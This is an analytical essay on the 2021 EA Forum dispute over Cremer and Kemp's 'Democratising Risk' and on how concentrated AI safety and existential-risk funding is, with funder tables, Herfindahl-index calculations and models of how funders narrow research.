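Several grantmakers replied in the thread. William MacAskill, who had skimmed the paper while on holiday, wrote that it pained him to hear that people had discouraged the authors or made them worry about funding. He said he was keen to fund "red team" work, meaning deliberate attempts to find faults, on effective altruism, longtermism and the practical conclusions people drew from them. He gave an email address and promised to try to consider suggestions, or pass them on, by the end of January. The offer was substantial because within about two months he was helping to choose grants for FTX's Future Fund.

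A grantmaker whom Cremer thanked as "Nick" wrote that such criticism would not count against the authors or their institutions in any funding decision he made. He said he was posting publicly so that other critics would worry less. Another commenter agreed with all of this and added that whoever had predicted that funders would be upset "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". This commenter was glad the authors had published, thought some of their points were valid, and thought discouraging such work could do harm. The head of EA Funds, which collects donations and distributes them as grants, said it was also interested in funding critiques of popular ideas in the movement.

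These replies are the best evidence against the senior scholars' fear. They were quick and public, and anyone who later felt punished could quote them. But Nick spoke only for his own decisions, and none of the commenters described a procedure that would stop a grantmaker from holding a grudge. All the replies came after the paper was out, too late for the authors to take the advice to withdraw it.

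Another commenter, who was about to start work at Open Philanthropy but was giving a personal view, argued that the fear had never been plausible. The Future of Humanity Institute, where Cremer was based, had dozens of researchers and regularly received Open Philanthropy grants. The commenter found it inconceivable that the funder would cut off such an institute over one paper. Kemp's centre at Cambridge did not appear in Open Philanthropy's grants database, and the commenter could find no sign that Open Philanthropy had funded the centre after 2015.

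The argument about Oxford is persuasive, at least for a funder that cared about the institute's other work. The Cambridge case is less clear, because the centre had no grants from the funder to lose but could still hope for one. The database doesn't show whether Open Philanthropy had turned the centre down or never received a proposal, so a nervous colleague could easily take the blank entry as a warning.

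### Was the paper unwelcome or just weak?

Rubi (now listed as Rubi J. Hudson), the commenter who objected to the paper's treatment of differential development, thought gaps in the paper's argument made it read as polemic. Hudson saw this as the main cause of the backlash. Reviewers may criticise a paper simply because they think it is bad. The commenter about to join Open Philanthropy similarly said that Cremer and Kemp had asked people to criticise the draft, and that some of the treatment they complained of sounded like criticism.

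Cremer wrote in the post that the best predictor of a negative reaction was how strongly a reviewer identified with effective altruism. This is consistent with both explanations, because committed effective altruists may resent an attack on their movement, and they are also likely to know the literature and notice what the paper left out. Cremer and Kemp gave no figures for this pattern, and even with figures, a sample of about twenty people, half of them chosen for their scepticism, would not have separated the two causes.

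Hudson's explanation could account for harsh reviews without explaining the alleged talk about money, which is the worst part of the story. A scholar who says "this will cost us our funding" is not complaining about quality, even if the same person also says "this section ignores the main counterargument."

Hudson seems to have seen this, and asked what the authors meant by saying that people had "tried to prevent" publication. Hudson also asked whether the threat of withdrawn funding was real or imagined, whether the criticised authors had been angry, and whether any of them had retaliated. These were the right questions, because "tried to prevent" could cover anything from a friend's advice to wait a year to a director's order. Cremer's long reply did not answer these questions.

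Other readers disliked parts of the paper but still thought the reported pressure was indefensible. One disagreed with many of its claims but considered it normal academic dissent, and couldn't understand why people had advised against publishing it. Another, who recommended grants, said criticism of orthodox views counted strongly in an applicant's favour "so long as it's well argued".

### May a funder turn down poor work?

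That proviso is reasonable, but it brings back the original problem, because the funder decides what is well argued. Hudson said the field would be in terrible shape if researchers lost funding for criticising the dominant view, but that nothing would be wrong if they lost it for criticising that view badly. Hudson also said funders had a responsibility to limit the reach of bad arguments that would do harm if people believed them.

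A commenter, David, answered that this would give funders the dictatorial power that the paper had warned about. Hudson then narrowed the claim to say that people shouldn't spend money on censoring bad ideas but don't have to spend it on promoting them. Hudson added that this didn't apply to Cremer and Kemp, and that their paper was no reason to cut anyone's grant. Cremer took the general remark as a hint that the two of them had consistently produced poor scholarship. Hudson apologised for giving that impression and explained that the worry was that a funder might keep paying for bad work because stopping would look like censorship.

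Guy, another commenter, proposed a stricter rule, that funding should never depend on agreement with the funder's views. Somebody objected that a Christian foundation can surely prefer applicants who accept the Bible, and an animal rights foundation can prefer those who care about animals. Guy agreed that this was legal and moral, but doubted that it was the best way to find out what is true. He added that a funder might begin by requiring only that researchers agree that animals matter morally. Because this is hard to measure, its staff judge applicants qualitatively, and over time they may come to favour people who share their more specific conclusions about how to help animals.

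This was the best argument in the exchange, and it applies easily to existential risk. Almost everyone would let a funder in that field require applicants to want to prevent catastrophes. The dispute is over how many other beliefs grantmakers unknowingly require when they judge a proposal's quality.

One participant doubted that there was a solution, saying it was obvious both that funders shouldn't pay for work they rationally believe to be poor or harmful and that a research community needs open dissent, but that nobody had explained how to reconcile the two. David suggested having more funders. The participant agreed that this would help in one respect, because if funders made up their own minds instead of deferring to one another, repeated rejection would be better evidence that someone's work was bad. But several funders who think alike are little better than one, and if funders disagree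 too much, some will pay for projects that others consider dangerous. Holden Karnofsky later described the same tension from the funder's side, writing in reply to other anonymous critics in *All of Holden Karnofsky's Comments + Replies* that a funder has to judge potential grantees but should try to do so without creating perverse incentives.

A case from outside existential risk, raised in the same thread, shows how hard it is to tell whether an idea has been rejected or ignored. Michael Plant, a philosopher who studies happiness, had spent six years urging effective altruists to measure charities by their effect on how people feel. He said that staff at GiveWell, which recommends charities, had dismissed him with vague objections that changed each time, and that he came to think they saw him as a crank. Readers offered this as another example of a movement that ignores its critics. Then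 an Open Philanthropy employee replied that he had investigated the subject in 2015, found the measures weak and the studies unconvincing, and followed Plant's writing since, but still disagreed. The employee had published notes from some conversations but never a write-up of his conclusion.

Plant replied that it would have helped to know this at the time, and he was right. A critic who hears nothing can't tell whether the funder rejected the argument or never read it. A short published explanation of the decision would at least have given Plant something specific to rebut.

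### Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's part

In her reply to Hudson, Cremer named Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works with Kemp's centre at Cambridge, as the reviewer who had asked for both a narrower focus and a wider comparison. He had also called the draft polemical several times.

An anonymous commenter found it "suspicious" that Hudson's complaints sounded similar and came from a new account, and brought up Ó hÉigeartaigh's name, while claiming not to know whether the two were the same person. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied under his own name, "I am not Rubi, and I don't know who Rubi is," and asked the moderators to check the accounts' IP addresses. He said he was on leave and would take no further part for the time being. He had not read the rest of the discussion or the current version of the paper, which he imagined was "greatly improved from the draft I saw". Hudson also denied any connection.

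He had read a draft and evidently thought it needed work, which is a normal response from a reviewer. Cremer did not accuse him of trying to stop publication or of warning about money, and it would be unfair to assume he was one of the unnamed scholars in the post.

The anonymous commenter's explanation is more useful as evidence than the accusation. The commenter wrote that openly disagreeing with the status quo would probably destroy any chance of being hired or funded by organisations in the movement. A moderator had meanwhile warned the commenter for rudeness to other users. The fear may have been exaggerated, but the commenter was reporting it first-hand, whereas Cremer and Kemp were describing other people's fears.

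Ó hÉigeartaigh has since given some evidence that criticism need not put a researcher's funding at risk. He now directs a Cambridge programme on the safety and governance of AI, and has repeatedly criticised AI companies in public, Anthropic in particular. Writing on the forum as sean o h some years after the dispute, he cited a critical essay from 2024 and said, as "one datapoint", that he had seen no sign that it affected the willingness of the main AI safety funders, including Coefficient Giving, to support him. A junior researcher who criticised the funders' own philosophy or judgement would be taking a bigger risk than he did as an established figure criticising a company. Still, he spoke out and reported what followed, which none of the worried scholars in Cremer's post had done.

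### The earlier draft with Torres

After publication, a commenter reported that Émile Torres had said on Twitter that they had co-authored a "penultimate version" of the paper. The commenter called it extremely deceptive that neither the paper nor the post had mentioned this. By then the forum had banned Torres, and many effective altruists regarded Torres as an enemy. If reviewers had known that Torres was involved, they might have been reacting to Torres rather than to the arguments.

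Cremer gave a full answer, which also appears among the comments of her forum account, CarlaZoeC. She said that Torres and Kemp had written a very early draft and invited her to look at it in December 2020. She found the arguments promising but wanted to rewrite much of the content and tone. Torres then surprised the other two by publishing large parts of the draft as a short book. After several video calls, the three agreed to stop working together. Cremer and Kemp removed Torres's sections and cited the book where they drew on it. Cremer said Torres accepted this plan.

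The two accounts conflict on timing. A penultimate draft would be one of the last before publication, but Cremer placed the collaboration at the very beginning, before a rewrite so thorough that it made little sense to call the result the same paper. The commenter paraphrased Torres's tweet, so "penultimate" may not have been Torres's own word. The accounts could agree if Torres meant the last version before Cremer and Kemp started again. Dated drafts would settle when the collaboration took place.

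It also remains unclear why Torres left. Cremer said that nobody had told her she couldn't publish with Torres and that she didn't recall anyone forcing them apart, but she allowed that somebody might have said something to Kemp. One of her own reasons for the split was that she wanted to start a discussion inside effective altruism, while Torres wanted to warn outsiders against it. Another was that she had realised by early 2021 that many effective altruists discounted anything attached to Torres's name.

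Cremer said that the hostile reviewers described in the post knew nothing of the early draft, and that none of their objections concerned Torres, except perhaps as an example of how critics get shut out. If so, Torres's involvement can't explain their behaviour. But this too is Cremer's recollection, and readers had to take her word for it just after she had acknowledged leaving out part of the history.

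Some readers became less willing to do so. One went back to Cremer's answer to the question "Do you hate longtermism?", which was that both authors were longtermists. This reader pointed out that the paper had at one stage had three authors, and that the third did hate longtermism. Other readers thought this was irrelevant, because pressure to suppress a paper is wrong whoever drafted it.

Both groups had a point. Cremer and Kemp had no obvious duty to list Torres as an author after removing Torres's sections from the paper, and they acknowledged the debt in their citations. But in the forum post, Cremer asked readers to judge how a community had treated the manuscript, and those readers would want to know that Torres, one of the movement's most disliked critics, had helped write the first draft. If Cremer had included two sentences about this in December 2021, much of the later explaining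 would have been unnecessary.

### Republication, and a fear without a penalty

The paper reappeared on 3 September 2024 as a fifty-page chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, which Beard edited with Tom Hobson. It is the second chapter, between the history of the field by Beard and Torres and the 2018 scheme for classifying catastrophes, which Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to write. By then, according to the publisher's notes, Cremer was a doctoral student in another Oxford research group and Kemp was a fellow at the Notre Dame Institute for Advanced Study.

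The new version kept the structure and the main argument, and nearly three years of criticism had not softened it. Cremer and Kemp now cited MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, a book that came out after the preprint, among the works that share the techno-utopian vision, but they did not update their count of citations to Bostrom. The most visible addition is a box of highlights at the front, which is blunter than the original abstract. In 2021 Cremer and Kemp had written that existing approaches "perhaps even run the risk of increasing harm". According to the box, the field "currently poses a high level of 'response risk'" and the approach serves the interests of elites who are adding to the danger. The box also contains references to other chapters, so the editors may have helped write it.

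The paper's publication also does not seem to have brought the penalty that the worried scholars expected. In her comment about Torres, Cremer wrote that effective altruists had so far been kind to her since the paper came out, and that people had become more aware of the danger of self-censorship. She later mentioned that FTX had been interested in funding several projects she cared about. Her relations with effective altruists worsened in a later dispute, after FTX collapsed, when she criticised the movement in the press and grew "rather sick" of hearing that she was arguing in bad faith.

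If Cremer's account is broadly right, the episode was a chilling effect without retaliation. Colleagues, not donors, discouraged publication, because they guessed how donors would react. Cremer and Kemp lost collaborators because of that guess, and would have lost them even if every grantmaker in the thread had been sincere in their promises. Those promises therefore don't refute the complaint, although they suggest that much of the damage was unnecessary.

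One case can't show how common such fears are, particularly when the authors published anyway. It also can't show that the fears are always groundless, since a funder has good reason to be generous towards a paper that is getting a lot of attention. But the post doesn't mention anyone asking Open Philanthropy what it would do before trying to stop the paper. Open Philanthropy later answered that question in a few sentences in a comment thread.

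## How concentrated is the money?

Cremer and Kemp also gave totals in their footnote listing the field's donors. Using Open Philanthropy's public database on 1 December 2021, they found that the organization had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and over $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risks. That makes about $332 million, all of it since the mid-2010s. The two recipients they singled out were the Future of Humanity Institute, which had received over $14 million, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University that had started with $55 million.

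These are large sums for a small field, but they don't show how concentrated its funding is. Without knowing what everyone else gave, a reader of the footnote can't tell whether Open Philanthropy supplied a third of the field's money or nearly all of it. Cremer and Kemp offered the list only as an indication of where the money came from, and warned that some of the AI grants had nothing to do with existential risk.

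### Coefficient Giving's own totals

The 2021 figures are small compared with recent funding. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (mostly training and recruitment) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than the footnote's total for all three causes over several years.

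Individual grants have grown too. The largest, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation that researches AI alignment. That is about two and a half times the total that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of Jaan Tallinn's giving, recommended for 114 organisations in its main 2026 round.

Biosecurity received $65 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. AI therefore gets several times as much as biosecurity, the next best-funded risk. The calculations below cover only AI safety, so they don't show who funds research on other risks, such as volcanoes or nuclear war.

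Even Coefficient Giving has had trouble predicting its own spending. In March, its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) said that AI grants might not increase dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time starting new organisations that would need the money later. Six months later, Coefficient Giving expected to nearly triple its AI grants.

### Everyone else

The best list of the other funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November 2026. Manifund runs a website where donors fund projects directly, and it compiled the list mainly to help people looking for grants. The table gives its figures in millions of dollars.

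| Funder | What it is | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, mostly for Tuna and Moskovitz | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Pools money from over a dozen donors | – | 100 |
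| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn's money, joined by Moskovitz's in 2026 | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | New pooled fund | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Pooled fund for urgent grants | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that also gives grants | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Fund of the German investor Jan Beckers | – | 10 |
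| Manifund | Funding website | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Small grants, formerly the Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **566** | **1,852** |

Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72% in 2025 to an expected 54% in 2026. Its own budget more than doubles, but the combined budgets of the other twelve funders grow more than fivefold, from $157 million to $852 million.

One funder's share doesn't show how the rest of the money is divided. Economists often instead use the *Herfindahl index*, which is the sum of the squares of all the funders' shares. Squaring gives large shares much more weight than small ones. The index is 1 if a single funder provides all the money and 0.1 if ten funders contribute equally.

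For 2025, the sum is:

- Coefficient Giving: 0.722² = 0.522
- Longview: 0.106² = 0.011
- The other funders together: 0.008
- Total: about 0.54

The same calculation for 2026 gives 0.33, of which Coefficient Giving contributes 0.29. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same score, which is slightly under two in 2025 and about three in 2026. US antitrust regulators call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 0.18, under their 2023 merger guidelines. AI safety is well above that threshold in both years, but regulators chose it for companies that might raise prices, so it doesn't show when concentration harms a research field.

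The large number of donors does little to change this. Manifund's grants database, Trace, contains more than 800 funders, but a donor who gives $1 million in 2026 adds about 0.0000003 to the index.

### How far can we trust the table?

Some of these numbers are close to guesses. The figure of $409 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025 combines two of its published grant lists, $324 million for AI and $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks. Some of the $85 million may have gone to risks other than AI. But the public lists also leave out some grants, including the $160 million for Resolution, so they can understate its spending too. If we use Coefficient Giving's own 2025 figure of $351 million instead, its share falls to 69% and the index to 0.50.

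Longview's total is harder to determine. In a post about its work in 2025, Longview reported directing over $50 million, including money for nuclear risk. Manifund found later statements that put the year's total at over $60 million and over $75 million. The $75 million figure covered all of Longview's causes.

The 2026 forecast for Longview has changed much more. When Manifund first published the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* that summer, Longview's running total had risen from $89 million to $266 million in six months. Manifund doubled that increase to estimate the full year, which gives $354 million. By November it had replaced this estimate with $200 million, a target from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. Using the earlier figure would lower Coefficient Giving's share from 54% to 50%.

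The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is the least certain of the large figures in the table. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that includes biological defence, cyber defence and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models. By 1 November it hadn't published a list of recipients. If the foundation gives only that $130 million, Coefficient Giving's share rises to 58%.

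The blanks in Manifund's table matter less. Astralis has no entry for 2025, although it raised and spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months. Even if it had spent all of that in 2025, Coefficient Giving would still have provided 69% of the total. Manifund also leaves out some funders, such as the Future of Life Institute, which listed eight grants worth $7 million for 2025. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page records $450,000 over two years for international meetings of scientists on AI risk. Packard is a large mainstream foundation, so its interest would be important if it grew, but grants of that size are too small to change the percentages much.

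Some money also appears twice in the total. Coefficient Giving awarded BlueDot $25.6 million over three years in 2025, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gives some of its money through Manifund. These overlaps are small compared with the $1.85 billion total, but multi-year grants are a bigger problem for estimating how much researchers have to spend in a given year. Coefficient Giving's $68 million renewal for the research group Epoch AI, for instance, covers three years.

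Trace can't settle these doubts because it relies on similar sources. Manifund says it used AI to assign most of the database's cause labels and fills gaps with its best guesses where funders don't report their donations. The database itemises only 9% of the Tactical Opportunities Fund's estimated giving.

Coefficient Giving's share for 2025 stays at around 70% under any reasonable choice of inputs, because no plausible correction to the other rows comes near its $351 million or $409 million. The fall in its share in 2026 is less certain, since it depends on several organisations giving away more money than they ever had before.

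### Governments, universities and companies

The table covers philanthropy, which is the right comparison for Cremer and Kemp's claim about donors. But a researcher who can find a job in government or at a university has less reason to worry about what donors think.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the UK's technology department, is the larger of the two government programmes for which there are good figures. It tests AI systems and researches ways to make them safer. AISI reports funding of £66 million per financial year, or about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. That would place it sixth in the 2026 table, just behind Macroscopic and Astralis. The grant to Resolution is nearly twice AISI's annual funding.

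Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. In the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress put its current allocation at $10 million, out of $55 million for AI research at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, gave the figure as $11 million and requested an increase to $28 million for the following year. Coefficient Giving expects to commit about ninety times as much to AI safety in 2026 as the US government spends on its main centre for testing advanced AI. Adding CAISI and the British institute to the table lowers Coefficient Giving's share from 54% to 51%.

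Most of this public money pays for the institutes' own staff, and outside researchers can't apply for it. The main exception is the Alignment Project, an international fund run by the British institute. In its first round, the fund awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, up to £1 million each. Not all of this is government money. The British government's press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, gives OpenAI's contribution as £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund also contributed, so adding the whole Alignment Project to the table would count some of their money twice.

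University budgets are almost impossible to include because people define AI safety differently. Some would count the salary of a professor who studies how to make AI systems reliable, for example, and others would not. Universities probably contribute little under a narrow definition limited to existential risk research, but they could contribute a great deal under a broad one that includes privacy, fairness and ordinary software reliability. Coefficient Giving would then look like one funder among many. The narrow definition seems fairer here because Cremer and Kemp's critique concerns the narrow field, but nobody has a reliable total under either definition.

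Counting the spending of AI companies' own safety teams could most change how concentrated the funding looks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report how they divide their computing power, and Anthropic supplied its own figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported that the 6% estimate covered a single week, 13 to 20 July. Anthropic itself decides which of its projects count as safety. AI companies spend so much on computing that even a 6% share could be a large sum. If a company spent $5 billion a year on research computing, 6% would be $300 million, more than any funder except Coefficient Giving expects to give.

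Headcounts suggest a smaller effort. In the Bloomberg opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) estimated that the people working on AI safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight. If that means 300 people, and each costs an employer $1 million a year, adding that $300 million to the total on top of the government institutes would reduce Coefficient Giving's share to 44%. Both inputs are rough, and the cost per person is an assumption, but they show that company spending could plausibly take the share below half.

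That would change who pays for safety research, but it wouldn't give a critic of the field many more sources of funding. A company's safety researchers depend on an employer that sells AI systems. Someone who wants to study whether humanity should build such systems at all, or whether the field has defined its subject badly, would probably still need a grant.

### Donors and decision-makers

The table mixes donors with the grantmakers who allocate their money, and counting them separately gives different answers.

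Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, and more than $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures. If the same proportion held for AI, which is uncertain, Good Ventures would have supplied about $330 million, or 58%, of the table's total for that year. Coefficient Giving's staff would still have allocated 72%. Recruiting more donors lowers the share that Good Ventures supplies, but not necessarily the share that Coefficient Giving's staff allocate, because new donors may rely on the same advisers.

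Dustin Moskovitz paid for $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and Tallinn paid for the rest. Moskovitz also planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. Counting those contributions with Coefficient Giving's budget raises the share connected to Moskovitz and Tuna from 54% to 56%, and the index from 0.33 to 0.35. But Coefficient Giving's staff didn't choose those grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund relied on twelve part-time recommenders, and Lightcone Commons has named fifteen evaluators for its own grants.

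A researcher who fears that one grantmaker dislikes their work gains more from having another person evaluate it than from having another donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has gone furthest in spreading decisions among different people. Besides its recommenders, about 40 people each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for faster grants. Those budgets total about $20 million, or 2% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit.

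Coefficient Giving also has many people making decisions. It has 43 staff on its AI-focused grantmaking teams, by Manifund's count, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. If we treated all 43 as separate funders with equal budgets, the 2026 index would drop from 0.33 to less than 0.05. That would greatly understate how concentrated decisions are, since the staff share an employer, a main donor and presumably much of their strategy. But the 0.33 figure overstates it by treating them as one decision-maker, and we can't tell from the index where between the two the right figure lies.

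Fields that don't depend on philanthropy can also have a high score. NASA pays for much of US planetary science, so that field would probably have one. But NASA usually asks panels of outside scientists to judge proposals, which gives people beyond the agency a say in what it funds. A proper comparison would need data on both the money and the number of independent judges in each field, and there doesn't seem to be good data on the number of judges for AI safety or most other subjects.

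Some of the people who make these decisions have also worked for more than one funder. Lowe Lundin runs the Transformative AI Fund and is one of the evaluators at Lightcone Commons, whose first round received about $2 million from that fund's predecessor. JueYan Zhang runs the Tactical Opportunities Fund and advises Schmidt Sciences on its AI safety programme. Michael Belinsky led that programme until July 2026 and then moved to the OpenAI Foundation. None of this is improper, and some overlap is expected in a small field, but an applicant rejected by one funder may meet similar opinions at the next.

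In September 2026 Coefficient Giving handed BlueDot its programme of grants for people changing careers, along with money to support it. Applicants now deal with a different organisation and different staff, but Coefficient Giving still pays for at least part of the programme.

The same thing happens among organisations that receive grants. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the AI safety research group FAR.AI named Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology among its principal supporters. Most small research organisations can't attract such a varied group, and FAR.AI might survive losing any one of them. But Open Philanthropy paid to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown think tank in Cremer and Kemp's footnote.

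## How could a few funders narrow research without ordering it?

A funder with half or more of a field's money can narrow its research without telling researchers what to conclude, and Cremer and Kemp never alleged that a donor had done that. Applicants may hide ideas they expect the funder to dislike. The funder may choose people who already share its outlook, researchers may defer to a few admired colleagues, and a donor may rule out whole subjects. These processes produce different evidence, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

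### Applicants who guess what funders want

Applicants can censor themselves based only on a guess about the funder, as in the dispute over "Democratising Risk". An applicant who expects an idea to offend the funder drops it before any grantmaker sees it.

Applicants in ordinary science have some reason to be cautious. Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds*, describe a study of the European Research Council that found a bias against applicants with a history of high-risk research. Most of the bias occurred at the first stage, when panel members read only a brief project description and the applicant's CV. Schweiger and colleagues think researchers might respond by proposing safer work, but their evidence for this response is weaker than their evidence for the bias.

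Gross (2024) models another reason for scientists to choose safe projects. Funders and employers can't directly observe how much effort or risk went into a project, so they reward scientists for results. A risky project that failed looks much like one that got little effort. A grantmaker who follows a few researchers closely may be able to tell the two apart, which is an advantage of a small field.

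If self-censorship is the main problem, many critical proposals will never be submitted, so they won't appear in a funder's records. Suppose twenty researchers have a critical idea, two of them apply, and the funder accepts both. The funder has accepted every critical proposal it received, and its staff can honestly conclude that they welcome criticism. An anonymous survey of researchers would reveal the ideas that were held back. A believable promise of tolerance should also bring in new proposals quickly, because the ideas already exist. The grantmakers who made such promises on the EA Forum in 2021 could have tested this by counting critical proposals before and after.

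### Choosing people who already agree

A funder's promise to tolerate dissent does much less to counter selection, because the researchers involved aren't hiding their views. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017), the philosophers Holman and Bruner show how a funder can change a field's conclusions without changing any researcher's mind.

Their example is a class of heart drugs. Irregular heartbeats came before most heart attacks, so drugs that suppressed them seemed likely to save lives. Bernard Lown, the Harvard cardiologist who proposed this in 1979, warned that the drugs could also make the problem worse. His group judged the drugs by whether patients died, which took years to find out. Other cardiologists, including Joel Morganroth, measured whether the drugs made heartbeats regular, which took days or weeks.

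Drug companies funded research that used the quicker method. They also arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US regulator should evaluate such drugs. When one researcher who had used the method found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. The researchers they kept funding published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on advisory panels. Regular heartbeats became the standard measure of success, even among researchers with no industry money. In 1989, a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased patients' chances of dying. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

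Morganroth had favoured the quicker method before he worked with the companies, which is why they chose him. He could truthfully say that the money hadn't changed his views.

A sceptic might still suspect that the money influenced researchers unconsciously. Holman and Bruner therefore built a simulation in which it can't:

- Twenty researchers compare two treatments. Treatment A works 50% of the time and treatment B 45%, but the researchers don't know this.
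- In each round, every researcher tests whichever treatment seems better, sees colleagues' results and updates their beliefs by the rules of probability. Without outside money, each runs between 50 and 100 trials.
- Researchers measure success differently, so some methods make B look better than it is.
- A company that sells B pays for extra trials by researchers whose methods exaggerate its success by more than a set margin.
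- Now and then a researcher leaves. The newcomer copies the method of someone already in the field, and is more likely to copy a productive researcher.

In the simulation, the community settles on the better treatment less often once the company starts funding researchers, even though nobody lies or changes methods for money. Larger grants make this worse. If a grant pays for 100 extra trials, an average funded researcher runs 175 trials and an unfunded colleague runs 75, so a newcomer is 2.3 times as likely to copy the funded researcher. If everyone starts with the same method, the funding has no effect because the company has nobody to favour.

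A public agency that rewards productive researchers makes matters worse. In the simulation, the agency funds anyone who runs more than 75 trials per round. Half of the researchers do so unaided, and nine in ten do with 20 extra trials from the company, so the agency mostly rewards people the company has already chosen. The agency improves the community's conclusions only if it ignores company-funded trials when it decides who qualifies. In AI safety, a new philanthropist who looks for strong publication records may likewise end up funding people who built those records with Open Philanthropy's money.

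The comparison with drug companies is imperfect because the simulated company sells the worse treatment and favours methods that exaggerate its benefits, whereas a philanthropist has no drug to sell and may have backed the better method. If so, the same process would help the field reach the truth sooner. Holman and Bruner's result therefore does not show whether existential risk funders have chosen badly, but it does mean that their grantees' honesty is no safeguard if they have.

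Selection by funders should change how many researchers hold each opinion without much changing what any one researcher thinks. Grantees would correctly report that nobody had pressured them, so the useful evidence would come from people whom funders turned down and people who left the field.

### How quickly a mild preference adds up

A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how a modest bias can compound. Suppose that 100 researchers split evenly between view A and view B, and that a single funder approves 60% of applications from people who hold A and 30% from people who hold B. Rejected applicants leave the field. The rest train the next cohort of 100, whose views split in the same proportion as their teachers'.

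In the first round, the funder backs 30 researchers who hold view A and 15 who hold view B, so the next cohort splits 2 to 1. The ratio doubles each round and reaches 8 to 1 after three rounds. About 89 of every 100 researchers then hold view A and 11 hold view B, although the funder still approves almost a third of the applications from view B's supporters.

Now give a second funder 28% of the money, which was roughly the share of AI safety philanthropy that came from everyone except Coefficient Giving in 2025. This funder has the opposite tastes, approving 30% of A's supporters and 60% of B's. If applicants go to the two funders in proportion to their money, the chances of approval are:

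- View A: 0.72 × 0.60 + 0.28 × 0.30 = 0.516
- View B: 0.72 × 0.30 + 0.28 × 0.60 = 0.384

The ratio now grows by a factor of 0.516 / 0.384, or about 1.34, in each round. After three rounds it is about 2.4 to 1. The second funder's tastes make a large difference:

| Second funder, with 28% of the money | A to B after 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same tastes as the first | 8 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 |
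| Approves 45% of each | 4.3 to 1 | 134 to 1 |
| Opposite tastes | 2.4 to 1 | 19 to 1 |

A funder with opposite tastes would only slow the drift unless it had half of the money, which is what it would take to hold the field at an even split. In reality, the drift would also be slower because researchers change their minds, find university jobs and arrive with views they didn't learn from a supervisor. The arithmetic would be the same if B were wrong and the first funder had good reasons to reject it.

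### A funder with no favourites

A central funder can narrow a field without preferring any view. In the 2017 paper *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, Shahar Avin imagined a funder that wants to fund only the most important projects but can't recognise them when they are too unfamiliar. Avin was at the Cambridge existential risk centre and helped write its 2018 scheme for classifying catastrophes.

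Avin's simulation uses a map on which every point is a possible research project. Similar projects lie close together, and the height of a point shows how much the result would matter. Researchers start at random points and spend two to seven years on each project. They then propose to move to the highest neighbouring point and compete for grants with newcomers from elsewhere on the map. A finished project has no value left for anyone else. Major discoveries also lower the value of similar projects and create a new hill elsewhere.

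Avin compared several ways of awarding grants over 50 simulated years. Under "peer review", the funder picks the most valuable proposals, but only from those within two steps of projects researchers have already tried. Under a lottery, it picks at random, and under "triage", it spends half the money by each method.

On maps with 10,000 or more possible projects, the lottery beat peer review. Reviewers kept choosing work close to what they knew, while the lottery sometimes funded work on hills that nobody had seen. Small maps had less unseen ground to miss, and an earlier version of the study, *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour*, found that choosing by past success did slightly better there than choosing at random.

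The results depend heavily on how far reviewers can see. Avin chose two steps partly because a study of real grant reviewers found that their scores fell sharply when more than about 70% of the key terms describing a proposal were new. If reviewers can see further, peer review does as well as the lottery, but triage does better even when they can see four or five steps.

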